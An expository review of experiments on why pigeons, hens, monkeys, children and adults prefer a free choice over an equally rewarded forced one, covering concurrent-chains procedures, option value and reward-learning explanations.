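# Why animals and people prefer a free choice to an equally rewarded forced one

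## How a preference for having a choice is measured

Preference for choice is the tendency to pick a route that leads to options over one that doesn't, even when both lead to the same reward. Experimenters have reported it in rats, pigeons, monkeys and humans. It is puzzling if behaviour is explained as the pursuit of reward, because an option that doesn't increase the reward should not be attractive. In these experiments, a free choice is a stage where the subject picks among two or more available actions, and a forced choice is a stage where only one is available, whether a computer, an experimenter or a disabled key has removed the alternative.

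Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, asked 58 adults to collect as many euro symbols as they could on a screen. Each trial began with two coloured squares. One square led to a pair of fractal images, and the participant could take either. The other also led to a pair of images, but a grey mark showed which one the computer had picked, and only the key for that image worked. If the trial was rewarded, a large green euro sign then appeared. Participants first practised both routes equally often, usually 48 times each, so they had learned which images were rewarded before they could pick a route themselves. They then took the square leading to the free choice on 64% of trials.

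The first stage separates wanting a thing from wanting to choose it. Picking one image over another would show only a preference for that image, so participants first pick between two squares. One square leads to a choice of two images and the other to a single image that is just as good, so picking the first square shows a preference for having the choice. Voss and Homzie popularised this two-stage design with rats in 1970, and most later studies use variations of it. The usual measure is the share of first-stage picks that go to the option that leads to a choice, with 50% meaning indifference.

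Experimenters can also measure the strength of the preference by raising the reward on the forced route until the subject no longer favors either route. In a follow-up with 36 new participants, Munuera and colleagues held the better free image at a 0.75 chance of reward and estimated that participants became indifferent when the forced image had a chance of about 0.88. This is only a rough measure of what the choice was worth to them, though, because no single symbol was worth a fixed sum. Participants received a flat 40 euros, having been told that 10 of it depended on performing every trial correctly. The researchers expect that a large enough payment per symbol would abolish the preference in most people.

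### Concurrent chains

With birds, the two stages are usually run as a procedure called concurrent chains. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, tested six hens with a version based on one that Catania (1975) devised for pigeons in *Freedom and knowledge*. Two white keys, the initial links, light up in the wall of a chamber. Each has a timer that runs out at irregular intervals, averaging 30 seconds, and the hen's next peck on that key opens its terminal link. The white keys then go dark, and either two coloured keys light up (a free choice) or only one does (a forced choice). The first peck after 20 seconds gives the hen three seconds at a hopper of wheat, though if it has just switched between two lit keys, it has to peck once more. Then the white keys come back on.

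Preference here is measured as a relative response rate, the pecks on the left initial-link key divided by the pecks on both initial-link keys. If two-thirds of the pecks fall on the left key, the bird prefers whatever follows it by two to one. Pecks in the terminal links are not a good measure of preference. *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* (Catania, de Souza and Ono, 2005) explains that a key that rewards fast pecking will collect more pecks than one that rewards slow pecking, whichever key the bird prefers. Chains separate preference from this effect because the bird chooses in the initial links and earns its food in the terminal links.

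Birds also favour one side, so experimenters swap the routes and compare. Suppose 64% of pecks go left when condition A is behind the left key, and 28% go left when A has moved to the right. The difference, 0.36, reflects the preference for A, and the midpoint, 0.46, estimates the share of pecks that would go left if both sides led to the same thing. The difference between free and forced choice is typically 0.1 or less. Catania, de Souza and Ono liken a difference of 0.05 to what one might see if one key offered 52.5 rewards an hour and the other 47.5. Side bias often drifts from week to week, which can easily hide an effect of that size. Cerutti and Catania (1986), in *Rapid Determinations of Preference in Multiple Concurrent-Chain Schedules*, therefore put both arrangements into a single session. A was on the left when the initial-link keys showed circles and on the right when they showed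 plus signs.

Two lit keys offer a choice that one does not, but they also make a fuller display and may carry more information. Catania had found that pigeons also prefer a display whose colours show which key produces a reward. To test whether birds simply prefer two lights to one, he lit a second key that never produced a reward, but found that this also made the display informative. In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (1980), Catania and Sagvolden avoided this problem by lighting four keys on both the free and forced routes. Only green keys produced rewards. The free route showed three green keys and one red, and the forced route showed one green and three red, so the number of keys, the variety of colours and the information in the display were equal.

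With young children, worksheets serve as the links. In a 2006 procedure by Tiger and colleagues, which Ackerlund Brandt (2013) reviews and builds on in *An Evaluation of the Value and Conditioning of Choice as a Reinforcer*, a child first picks one of three worksheets, each with a plate behind it. One plate holds five identical treats, from which the child may choose after pointing to the right picture on the sheet. Another holds a single treat, which the experimenter hands over. The third is empty, to check that the child can tell the sheets apart. Ackerlund Brandt stresses that the conditions must be offered side by side. When children meet one condition at a time, they tend to work equally hard for a treat they like whether or not they may pick it, and the preference appears only when they can choose between the two conditions.

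### Three meanings of "equally rewarded"

The claim that subjects prefer a free choice to an equally rewarded forced one depends on what has been made equal, which can be the programmed reward, the best available reward or the reward the subject obtained. The experiment with the euro symbols includes all three. Most participants completed three blocks of trials with the settings below; ten completed a four-block version of the same scale.

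| Block | Forced image pays | Free images pay | Obtained after forced | Obtained after free | Free route picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 65% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.730 | 62% |
| Certain | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.989 | 66% |

Programmed reward is equal when the experimenter sets the same odds, delay and amount for every action on both routes, as in the low block. An animal may still prefer one action for other reasons, such as the location of the key. In some of Goldsmith's conditions, the single forced key varied in location, while the free route lit keys in both places. A hen that preferred one location would find it lit on every free trial but on only about half of the forced ones, so she might choose the free route for that location rather than for the choice. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026)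 raises this concern about pigeons, because two of the three birds that clearly preferred the free route also strongly preferred one location.

Programming the same schedule on both keys also does not guarantee that the bird gets equal food from them. With independent timers, a bird that pecks mostly on the left enters the left terminal link more often and so eats more often after pecking left, which may strengthen the habit. When Goldsmith linked the timers to even out the entries, the hens' preference was weaker than before. Catania, de Souza and Ono instead let unclaimed entries accumulate on each key, so the bird could collect them later.

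The best available reward is equal when the best free action yields as much as the forced one, whatever the other free actions yield. The medium and certain blocks meet only this standard. Someone who picked images at random would earn 0.5 on average on the free route in both blocks, against 0.75 (medium) and 1 (certain) on the forced route. This makes it harder to explain a preference for the free route by a hope of higher reward. Subjects may still make mistakes, or fear making them. Munuera and colleagues found that about 28% of their participants behaved as if the worse image lowered the value of the free route, even though they seldom or never picked that image. These participants chose the free route less often as the gap between the images widened.

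Obtained reward is what the subject actually received. In the table, it was slightly lower after free choices in every block, though the difference was statistically significant only in the certain block, so extra reward cannot explain the 64%. Some experimenters make the rewards equal by yoking, which means repeating the subject's earlier free choices in the forced condition. A yoked child gets the same treats in the same order, but perhaps not when the child wants them. For example, a child who chose a cracker yesterday after several sweets may get a cracker today without wanting one.

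Ackerlund Brandt lists momentary shifts in preference, variety and the apparent amount on offer among the ordinary advantages that choice may have. Using identical treats removes the first two. Five treats on one plate may still look like more food than one on the other, and Schmidt and colleagues removed that difference in 2009 by putting five on each plate.

### What an option is worth

The advantage that yoking fails to remove has an exact form. Let X and Y be the rewards that two items would give. Option value is the extra reward expected from being able to pick the best one later, over being tied to one of them now:

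option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

where E stands for the average over all the ways things might turn out. Take two snacks, each worth 1 or 0 on a given day with even odds, depending on the eater's appetite, and let the two appetites vary independently. Four cases are equally likely: both snacks are worth 1, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Someone who chooses on the day gets 1 in three cases out of four, an average of 0.75. Someone tied to one snack gets 0.5. The option value is 0.25. With a third such snack, the average for the person who chooses rises to 0.875, so each further option adds less than the one before.

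If the snacks are identical, they are worth 1 on the same days and 0 on the same days, so neither is ever the better pick. The average worth is then 0.5 with or without a choice, and the option value is zero, which makes identical snacks the cleaner test. In general, for snacks like these, the option value is half the probability that the two differ in worth on a given day.

Option value also requires that the chooser can tell which item is better before picking. In the low block of the euro experiment, one image may be about to pay and the other not, but participants can't see which. They can only compare the average payoffs, which are both 0.5, so the free choice has no option value. Option value is also zero when one option is always at least as good as the other. Catania, de Souza and Ono describe a diner choosing between a restaurant that serves seafood and meat and one that serves only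 seafood. If the diner always prefers seafood, having meat on the menu doesn't improve the meal. Their pigeons faced a similar pair of routes. Both routes had a green key that delivered food after 20 seconds. One also had a yellow key that delivered food after 40 seconds, and the other had a red key that never delivered any. The birds hardly ever pecked the yellow key. It delivered no food there, so food from it cannot explain any preference for the green and yellow pair.

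Philosophers call a thing instrumentally valuable when someone values it for what it leads to, and terminally valuable when someone values it for itself. (The "terminal" in "terminal link" only means last.) Option value is instrumental. If an experiment reduces it to zero and still finds a preference for choice, the subject prefers choosing even though it gains nothing from it at that moment. This doesn't settle whether the subject values choosing for itself, because a thing can stay attractive long after it stops being useful.

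### How rewards teach values

Learning theory has a simple account of how that could happen. An animal keeps an estimate V of how much reward follows a situation or an action, and after each outcome r it corrects the estimate:

V becomes V + a(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The rule comes from the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner. Niv and Schoenbaum (2008) illustrate it in *Dialogues on prediction errors* with a bottle of old Bordeaux. The owner gives it a 70% chance of being good, opens it, finds it delightful and raises the estimate for the next such bottle to 85%. This implies a learning rate of 0.5, because 0.70 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.85. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate would have risen to 0.73.

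V is a cached value, a stored summary of past outcomes that the learner uses without working out the consequences again. It includes how much reward there was, but not what the reward was or why it came. Niv and Schoenbaum imagine a drinker who sees a wine label, watches beer come out and enjoys it as much as the wine. The drinker would surely notice the difference, but the reward prediction error would be zero.

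The same idea applies to a sequence of events. If a cue leads to another situation that has its own value, that value counts towards the cue's prediction error, along with any immediate reward. Suppose a coloured square always leads to a forced image whose learned value is 0.75, and the learning rate is 0.2. The square's value starts at 0, rises to 0.15 after one trial and 0.27 after two, and gradually approaches 0.75, although the square itself never delivers a reward. It has become a conditioned reinforcer, something that is rewarding because it has been repeatedly paired with reward. Niv and Schoenbaum explain the appeal of money this way. The free square is harder to value because it leads to two images, each with its own value. Many standard models give it the value of the better image, which in the medium block is also 0.75, so under this rule neither square should be preferred.

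An animal that has lived where having options led to more reward may have learned a value of 0.75 for situations with a choice and 0.5 for those without. If both routes in a laboratory give an average reward of 0.5, and the animal's learning rate is 0.1, the extra 0.25 shrinks by a tenth on each visit to the free route, to about 0.09 after ten visits and 0.01 after thirty. The animal will therefore prefer the free route for a while, even though it no longer brings more reward. A preference that stays stable over hundreds of trials requires either very slow learning or another explanation.

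### Where the preference might come from

Catania and Sagvolden suggested two possible origins for the preference in their pigeon study. The first is "ontogenic": animals may learn during their lifetimes that whatever they want at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. The second is "phylogenic": evolution may have favoured animals that prefer to have a choice, whatever their own experience.

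If the preference for having a choice was learned, it is a stored value from settings where having options led to better rewards, and it persists where they no longer do. The snack arithmetic gives the preference's initial strength, and the learning rule gives the rate at which it declines.

Evolutionary explanations have since come to focus on control, the degree to which an agent's actions change what happens next. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have become rewarding in itself because, in the environments where learning systems evolved, animals that sought it gained more control over their surroundings and more reward in the long run.

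A more recent proposal is that the preference is a by-product of how rewards are learned. A learner that values a free choice by the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to overvalue it. So will a learner that counts an outcome as slightly more rewarding when it picked that outcome itself (a free-choice bonus). A learner that comes to like an item better for having chosen it may also overvalue free choice. This proposal doesn't fit neatly into either of Catania and Sagvolden's categories. The learning mechanisms are inherited, and each individual acquires the preference through its own experience, but having a choice may never have brought more reward than having none, either for that individual or for its ancestors.

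## Experiments with pigeons, hens, rats and monkeys

In 1970, Voss and Homzie gave rats two paths through a maze to the same outcome. One path was direct and the other offered a choice of routes, and the rats took the one with the choice. *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) cites this as evidence that animals may prefer having options. Voss and Homzie went further and concluded that choice has value in itself, which Munuera and colleagues call open to debate. A branching path gives a rat more to explore than a direct one, and rats don't always want the easiest way to food. Carder and Berkowitz (1970) found in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* that rats prefer earned food to free food when the work is light. Most later researchers used keys or screens, which make it easier for the two options to look alike and give equal rewards.

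### Two live keys against one

In Catania's 1975 experiments with concurrent chains, the free route lit two keys that could produce food and the forced route lit only one. According to Goldsmith, who re-plotted the results, the free choice switched sides seven times for each of three birds. In 20 of these 21 switches, the bird's pecking on the white keys shifted towards the side that now led to the free choice. Catania also found that the preference didn't depend on how many pecks the birds made for each delivery of food, so they did not prefer the free route simply because it took less work.

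The pigeons might have preferred informative colours only because they liked mixed colours, so Catania also ran a version with two colours on one side and one on the other, in which both keys led to food and colour gave no information about it. He concluded that variety did not explain the preference for informative keys.

Catania and Sagvolden tested four pigeons with displays that carried equal information. The free-choice display had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice display had one green and three red. When the odd-coloured key could be in any of four places, finding it gave two bits of information in either display. The researchers first varied the odd key's position at random, then fixed it where a bird had been pecking either quickly or slowly. The birds preferred free choice throughout, and the strength of their preference did not vary systematically with their pecking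 rates.

Catania and Sagvolden also lengthened the wait for food, from 10 to 20 to 30 seconds. For two of the four birds, the preference grew as the experiment went on. Catania, de Souza and Ono later reasoned that the preference should grow with the wait if the start of a free choice is itself slightly rewarding, because that small reward would matter more when the food comes later. A result from two of four birds is only weak evidence for this.

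### Area, food signals and location

Two keys give a pigeon twice the pecking area of one key of the same size. In *Key area versus number of keys in the pigeon's preference*, Catania and Reich (1982) equalised the area and still found a preference for two keys. They concluded that pigeons prefer having two separate rewarded actions, and that room for more varied pecking doesn't explain the preference. Cerutti and Catania (1997) studied the same problem in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*. Summarising these tests, Catania, de Souza and Ono report that the number of keys mattered more than the pecking area, whether the keys were large or small.

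The number of food signals is harder to equalise. A green key that has often produced food becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and Catania and Sagvolden's free route showed three green keys while the forced route showed one. A bird might prefer three such keys to one without caring about the choice. The main argument against this explanation is indirect. If every extra signal added to the attraction, pigeons should prefer a choice among many keys to a choice between two, but according to Catania, de Souza and Ono, the preference does not reliably increase with the number of alternatives.

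Their own experiment, in which the birds almost never pecked one of the two free keys, doesn't remove the extra signal either. The yellow key had led to food when it appeared alone in training, so the free route still showed two food signals and the forced route only one. But the experiment does help with two other explanations.

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* suggests that a liking for one key location may be one source of the apparent preference for free choice. In the experiment by Catania, de Souza and Ono, the green key was in the middle of the top row on both routes, and all the food came from pecks on it. The free route therefore gave the birds no better access to a favourite feeding place than the forced one did. Location is unlikely to explain these birds' preference, but this result doesn't show how much it contributed in experiments where the forced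 key changed position.

The second possible explanation is that the birds were avoiding the red key, which never produced a reward, and had no interest in the yellow one. To test this, the researchers removed the yellow key for four birds, leaving green alone on one route and green with red on the other. If the birds were avoiding red, they should have kept preferring the route without it. Instead, their preferences moved back towards the starting level, though one bird's behaviour became too variable to interpret. When the researchers restored the yellow key for the other three, their preferences shifted towards the route with that key again.

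All five pigeons shifted towards the free route when they first met it, but two shifted only slightly and one only for a while. Ten of the 12 changes of condition moved the preference in the expected direction. If each change had been equally likely to move the preference either way, ten or more would have gone in the expected direction about 2% of the time.

The main results leave out two more birds. Equipment and programming faults spoiled the first sessions of one. The other pecked the left key so heavily that it hid any effect of what the keys led to. The researchers defend leaving such birds out by comparing them to preparations in biology, which experimenters discard when they aren't viable. This rule is risky with seven birds, because an experimenter could discard the ones that don't show the effect. It probably did little harm here, because the first bird's data resembled those of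 a bird they kept, and the second also came to prefer the free route after much more training.

### The hens

Catania worked on all of these pigeon experiments except the recent one on location. Goldsmith repeated Catania's 1975 arrangement in another laboratory, with six hens. The free choice changed sides seven times for each hen, and the preference followed it in 38 of the 42 changes. Five of the six hens showed the pattern. The effect was somewhat weaker than in Catania's pigeons, perhaps because his had been through 144 pilot sessions, while the hens had 14 days of training with no free choices. One hen's preference disappeared when Goldsmith cut the sessions in each condition from 14 to 7.

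Goldsmith repeated the whole series twice with the same hens. The second series used the linked timers, which evened out entries to the two routes. The third also used linked timers, but they ran for an average of 10 seconds instead of 30.

| Timers on the white keys | Changes that followed the free choice | Average change in the share of left pecks, lowest and highest hen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30 seconds | 38 of 42 | 0.024 and 0.127 |
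| Linked, 30 seconds | 33 of 42 | 0.036 and 0.069 |
| Linked, 10 seconds | 28 of 42 | 0.013 and 0.037 |

Chance alone would give about 21 of 42. In the last column, Goldsmith averaged the size of the changes regardless of their direction, so a hen that pecked at random would still score above zero. The lowest score in the first series, 0.024, came from the one hen that showed no preference for the free route. By that standard, most of the hens in the third series were close to indifferent.

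Goldsmith had expected the third series to strengthen the preference. Shortening the first stage usually makes birds more strongly favour a route that gives more or faster food. If a free choice worked like a little extra food, shortening the first stage should have had the same effect. Goldsmith suggests that seven sessions per condition may have been too few, or that the preference was too weak to persist when the hens had to respond quickly.

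The hens' preference may also have faded over time. The same hens went through all three series in sequence, over some 240 daily sessions, so a slow fade would have produced a similar decline whatever Goldsmith did with the timers. But two hens showed a larger average change in the second series than in the first, which doesn't fit a steady fade. Earlier experience could affect a bird's preference in other ways, and the pigeon experiments in *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice* varied that experience deliberately.

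The hens made little use of the choice. They rarely switched between the two lit keys, and two of them pecked the right-hand key whatever its colour. In 33 of 48 comparisons, they were also slower to make their first peck when two keys were lit. Goldsmith infers that having the option must be rewarding even when the hen doesn't use it. That is possible, but the location objection also applies to hens with a fixed favourite side.

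### Pigeons that chose not to choose

*Escape from freedom* (Hayes, Kapust, Leonard and Rosenfarb, 1981) reported the opposite preference, for the forced choice. Goldsmith describes the procedure. One route led to two keys. The red key gave the pigeon food at once, for 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.25 seconds depending on the condition, and the green key gave 4 seconds of food after a delay. The other route led only to the green key. Each stage required a single peck. A dark period at the end made all trials equally long, so taking the quick food didn't let a bird start the next trial sooner. The first 20 of the 50 trials in each session offered one route at a time, so that the birds sampled both.

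When the red key gave the longest access to food, the birds strongly preferred the free route, which had two keys, and always pecked red there. This is weak evidence of a liking for choice, because the forced route, which had only the green key, gave no immediate food. As the immediate meal shrank, the birds came to prefer the forced route, and when they did enter the free route they began to peck green. To check that the birds weren't following a favourite position, Hayes and colleagues shuffled the red and green keys and moved the forced route to the other side, and the pigeons still chose the forced route. A last experiment showed that the pigeons didn't dislike the mere presence of a second key.

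The yellow key in the experiment by Catania, de Souza and Ono was also the worse of two options, yet having it available made a route slightly more attractive. The difference may be that the birds hardly ever pecked yellow, while a red key that gives food immediately is tempting. A pigeon that sometimes gives in and takes a quarter of a second of food loses most of a meal, and the forced route prevents this. If so, the pigeons avoided a choice that they tended to make badly, and the result is compatible with a small liking for choice that was outweighed by the food lost through bad picks. Goldsmith similarly concludes that better food outweighs the appeal of choosing.

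In 1999, Suzuki looked for the same avoidance in long-tailed macaques, using a similar two-stage procedure that varied the probability of food. Perdue and colleagues report that the monkeys did not prefer the route that gave them only the better alternative, and that they chose the free route more often when it contained more of the better alternatives. The number of good options therefore seems to matter to macaques, whereas Catania, de Souza and Ono found no reliable effect of number in pigeons. An explanation based on the number of food signals remains more plausible for the macaques than for the pigeons.

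### Monkeys that set their own task order

Perdue and colleagues tested six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys with a different kind of choice. The monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor on a screen and complete four short computer tasks. In one they chased a moving circle, and in another they learned by trial and error which of two pictures was rewarded. In the third they matched a picture to a sample immediately, and in the fourth they did so after a delay. Each task had four trials, and the monkeys got a banana-flavoured pellet for each correct one. The four tasks together made up a block.

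At the start of a block, the monkey picked one of two icons. The first led to a menu from which it could take the four tasks in any order. If it picked the second, the computer set the order and showed one task at a time, though the monkey still had to move the cursor to each task to begin it. The monkey had to finish all four tasks either way, so the work, movements, variety and number of pellets available were the same. Keeping variety equal is a useful precaution with capuchins, which are omnivores that tire of monotonous food (Addessi, Mancini and colleagues, 2010).

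The rewards were equal only if the monkeys did the tasks equally well on both routes. In earlier experiments with similar tasks, rhesus monkeys had scored better on tasks they picked themselves, and capuchins had improved on some measures when they chose the order of the tasks. The same effect here would have earned the monkeys slightly more rewards on the free route. Perdue and colleagues therefore used easy tasks that the monkeys almost always got right, which made the rewards about equal.

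The computer either drew its order at random or copied the one the monkey had most recently chosen. The copied order was a strict yoked control because each monkey's preferred order hardly changed from block to block. When the computer copied the order, the monkey got the sequence it liked whichever icon it picked, and the two options differed only in whether the monkey chose the order itself.

At first no monkey showed a preference under either arrangement. The researchers had been changing the icons every 50 blocks and suspected that the monkeys treated both icons as start buttons. Even when five of the monkeys kept the same pair of icons for about 500 blocks, with the copied order as the alternative, none preferred the free choice. The preference appeared when the icons stayed the same for 500 blocks and the alternative was a random order. Perdue and colleagues then ran two more sets of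 500 blocks with the random order, each with new icons, followed by three sets with the copied order. The averages below come from their figures for individual animals.

| Alternative to free choice | Set of icons | Capuchins: free picks | Capuchins with a significant preference | Rhesus: free picks | Rhesus with a significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | First | 65% | 5 of 6 | 53% | 2 of 5 |
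| Random order | Second | 64% | 5 of 6 | 61% | 3 of 5 |
| Random order | Third | 80% | 6 of 6 | 80% | 5 of 5 |
| Monkey's own earlier order | First | 45% | 0 of 6 | 50% | 1 of 5 |
| Monkey's own earlier order | Second | 53% | 2 of 5 | 52% | 2 of 5 |
| Monkey's own earlier order | Third | 48% | 0 of 5 | 58% | 4 of 5 |

By the third set, all 11 monkeys clearly preferred the free choice to a random order. But a random order is not as good as a chosen one. Perdue and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys' favourite tasks were probably the quicker ones, so a monkey that did them first got its pellets earlier in the block. However, they note that in the third set the preference appeared within the first 40 blocks, before the monkeys could have learned much about the timing of pellets with the new icons. This isn't decisive, because after a thousand blocks a monkey may have learned to look for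 the icon that lets it start with its favourite task.

When the forced order copied the monkeys' own earlier selections, most of their preference for the free choice disappeared. The capuchins picked the free icon less than half the time in the first set and were close to indifferent in the second and third. By the third set, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred the free choice, and the five together picked it 58% of the time on average. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, write that the monkeys still preferred choice in this condition, which is too strong for the group as a whole. The monkeys mainly wanted to do the tasks in the order they liked, and some rhesus monkeys may also have liked choosing it.

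Even this smaller effect is uncertain, because the monkeys sometimes strongly preferred the icon that removed the choice. Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey ever did, but they tested only for a preference for the free icon. In their data, Logan, a capuchin, picked the copied order on 77% of blocks in the first set, and Han, a rhesus monkey, picked the random order on 61%. Over roughly 480 blocks, neither can be luck. Perhaps these two liked the look of a particular icon. If so, a modest preference for the free icon in a single set could have the same cause, though it would be a remarkable coincidence if all 11 monkeys liked the look of the free icon in the third random-order set.

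Englund and Cronin describe a 2018 study in which Perdue and Brown found another sign that monkeys value open options. Capuchins chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward overall. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and if the monkey kept ignoring it, it vanished. Picking the shrunken icon restored it to full size. The capuchins occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

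The two icons gave equal rewards on average, so keeping the less-liked one available did not change how much food the monkeys got in the long run. The pigeons similarly showed a small preference for a route with a yellow key that they hardly pecked, but the capuchins actively kept their less-liked option. They may have had other reasons for doing so, since a shrinking picture attracts attention and a monkey might enjoy making it grow back, whether or not it cares about losing the option.

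### Size, consistency and spread

The preference is small in birds, a difference of about 0.05 in the share of pecks for the route with the rarely pecked yellow key. Catania, de Souza and Ono argue that a small but general preference could add up over many decisions, and that it may be stronger when other rewards are weak, for instance when the animal isn't hungry. Their pigeons were at about 80% of their normal weight. Perdue's monkeys ate their full daily ration whether they worked or not, and their preference for choice over a random order was much larger. This is only weak evidence that hunger reduces the preference, because the species, the task and what the choice was worth also differed.

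With enough training, animals fairly consistently prefer a free choice to a forced one. The preference is less consistent under stricter controls, as in the experiments with linked timers for hens and a copied order for monkeys. Researchers have found a preference for free choice in rats, pigeons, hens, capuchins and two species of macaque. Englund and Cronin note that most research on choice and control has used primates, and they call for work on reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates.

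The experiments used very few animals. The first experiment of Catania (1975), Catania and Sagvolden's study, the yellow-key experiment, Goldsmith's thesis and the monkey study by Perdue and colleagues used at most 31 in total, including the two pigeons left out of the yellow-key results. Each animal went through dozens or hundreds of sessions or blocks and served as its own comparison, so the evidence about a particular animal can be good. The evidence about pigeons or capuchins in general is much weaker, especially since individuals differed so much. One hen in six showed no preference, and with the copied order the capuchins' averages fell on both sides of 50%.

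## Experiments in which children and adults choose to choose

An experimenter can tell a child in one sentence what each route leads to, while a pigeon needs weeks to learn it. Children will also work for identical sweets, so choosing between them has no option value.

### Identical sweets

In 2006, Tiger and colleagues tested six preschoolers with worksheets that led either to a choice among five identical sweets or to a single sweet. Five of the children preferred the worksheet that led to a choice, though for two of them the preference faded after several sessions. The sixth child preferred the single sweet.

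In the master's thesis *Choosing Choice*, which repeats part of this work, Penman (2016) describes how Tiger and colleagues then varied the number of sweets. Three children who had kept preferring a choice could take one sweet from either a plate of two or a larger plate, which grew from 4 sweets to 8, 12 and 16. They picked the larger plate more often as it grew. The other three children did not prefer a choice among five sweets to a single sweet, but they came to prefer the choice as the plate grew to 10 and then 15.

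The children got one sweet per trial no matter how many were on the plate, so picking from 16 identical sweets was no better than picking from four. A full plate may look like more food. Children may also have learned at home or in shops that a bigger selection is more likely to contain something they want, and they may expect this even when the sweets are identical.

In 2009, Schmidt and colleagues put five sweets behind both worksheets. Five of six children still preferred to pick their own, and the sixth showed no clear preference. The researchers repeated the test with office stickers, which they expected children to care little about, and all seven children preferred to pick the sticker themselves. The sight of more sweets therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still be why the preference grew with the number of sweets.

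These experiments tested too few children to show how common the preference is. Ackerlund Brandt tested 30 from one university preschool, aged 31 to 62 months. Each child first chose between pairs of foods from a set of 16, and the food they picked most often became the reward. On each trial the child faced three identical stacks of picture cards. One stack had a drawing of a hand pointing at the child in front of it, another had a hand pointing at the experimenter, and the third had a blank sheet. A plate with five identical pieces of the favourite food stood behind each of the two stacks with hands, and an empty plate stood behind the third. The child touched a stack and named the object on a card from it. The child then took a piece of food if the hand pointed at the child, got a piece the experimenter had picked if it pointed at the experimenter, and got only praise if the sheet was blank.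 Trials started 15 seconds apart whichever stack the child touched, so neither of the stacks with hands led to food more often than the other.

Twenty of the 30 children preferred to pick for themselves, ten were indifferent, and none preferred the experimenter's pick. The strength of the preference varied a lot. On every trial, one boy touched the stack that let him choose, while several others did so on nine or ten of 15 trials. Four children at first treated the two stacks that led to food alike, and came to prefer choosing only after they had tried both. The ten indifferent children rarely touched the stack with the empty plate, so they could evidently tell the stacks apart.

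Ackerlund Brandt sorted the children by looking at graphs of their picks, and some children in different groups had similar results. One boy in the indifferent group opted to choose for himself an average of 8.4 times per session and took the experimenter's pick 5.4 times. A boy in the other group averaged 9 and 5.7. A different judge might have moved a few children either way, but could hardly have found a group that preferred the experimenter's pick. The child who most favored it did so by little more than one pick in 15.

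If children learn the preference from choices that turn out well, older children should show it more often. Ackerlund Brandt compared children under four with children over four and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). This is weak evidence against learning, because the oldest child was just over five, and with 30 children only a large difference would have reached significance.

Other small studies have found less evidence of a preference for choice. Penman tested five children with ten identical sweets on the choice route and one on the other. Only one child came to clearly prefer the choice. Another picked it more than half the time but erratically, two split their picks almost evenly between the food routes, and one took the single sweet on 63% of trials. Penman used the same colours for every child, green for the choice, yellow for the single sweet and red for nothing, so a child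 who liked yellow would have seemed to dislike choosing. Two children seemed to follow rules of their own. One worked through the colours in a fixed order, sometimes whispering it to herself, and the other told Penman that she loved all the colours the same and had to be fair to them.

In 2013 Sellers and colleagues tested four children with developmental disorders. Two preferred to choose when choosing offered a variety of favourite foods, but only one still did when both options led to the same food. Sran and Borrero (2010), in *Assessing the Value of Choice in a Token System*, also found that the preference for choosing varied among the three children whose preferences they tested.

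Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Choice versus no choice*, pooled 22 experiments that behaviour analysts published between 2000 and 2022. Of 131 participants, 103 (79%) preferred to have a choice, 20 (15%) had no preference and 8 (6%) preferred not to have one. The 79% is probably a little high for equal rewards, because some children were counted again when researchers retested them, and some experiments, such as Sellers and colleagues' first, offered more variety on the choice route.

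Kim and colleagues also report that the preference failed to last in 14 of the 18 experiments in which they could follow it over time. This count overstates how often the preference fades on its own, because they counted a preference as lasting only if participants didn't switch, and in six experiments the researchers had deliberately changed the rewards or the effort to see whether the preference would change. But Tiger and colleagues changed nothing in their first experiment, and the preference still faded in two of five children.

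### What children will give up to choose

Tiger and colleagues also measured how hard three children would work for the choice. The children always had to complete one task for the single sweet. For the choice, they had to complete two tasks at first, and then 3, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32. Penman and Ackerlund Brandt both report that the children still favoured the choice when it took more work, while Kim and colleagues list the experiment as one in which extra effort switched the preference. Both descriptions can be right if the children switched to the single sweet only at the higher steps. Kim and colleagues also list the choice plates as holding 8 or 16 sweets, so the children may have been working partly for what looked like more food.

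In 2010 Tiger, Toussaint and Roath raised the number of tasks within a single session until the child stopped. Two of three children did more tasks for a sweet they could pick than for one they couldn't. Penman found similar persistence in three children who had come to prefer having a choice. Two of them preferred it only after she added more sweets or a variety of sweets. All three kept choosing it even when it took far more tasks than the single sweet.

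Better food has more effect on the preference for choice than extra work does. In 1997 Fisher and colleagues gave three children aged 8 to 13 two keys to press. When both keys led to the same foods, all three mostly pressed the one that let them choose between two items. When the choice key instead led to two foods they didn't much like, and the other key delivered a favourite food at least some of the time, all three switched to the no-choice key. Goldsmith drew the same conclusion from pigeons.

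### Adults who know the odds

Adults might choose to choose because they are curious about the options, want to explore them to find the best, or want variety. Munuera and colleagues designed their first experiment with the euro symbols to rule out these motives. In it, 58 adults took the free route on 64% of trials. If any of these motives explained that preference, it should weaken once participants knew the images well.

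In the certain-reward block, after about 12 practice trials, participants almost always picked the free image that was certain to be rewarded. The forced image was also certain to be rewarded, so the free route could bring neither information nor extra reward, and participants risked picking the wrong image by mistake. They still took the free route about as often as in the other blocks. Curiosity and exploration can't explain this. A wish for variety doesn't fit well either, because most participants picked the same free image every time.

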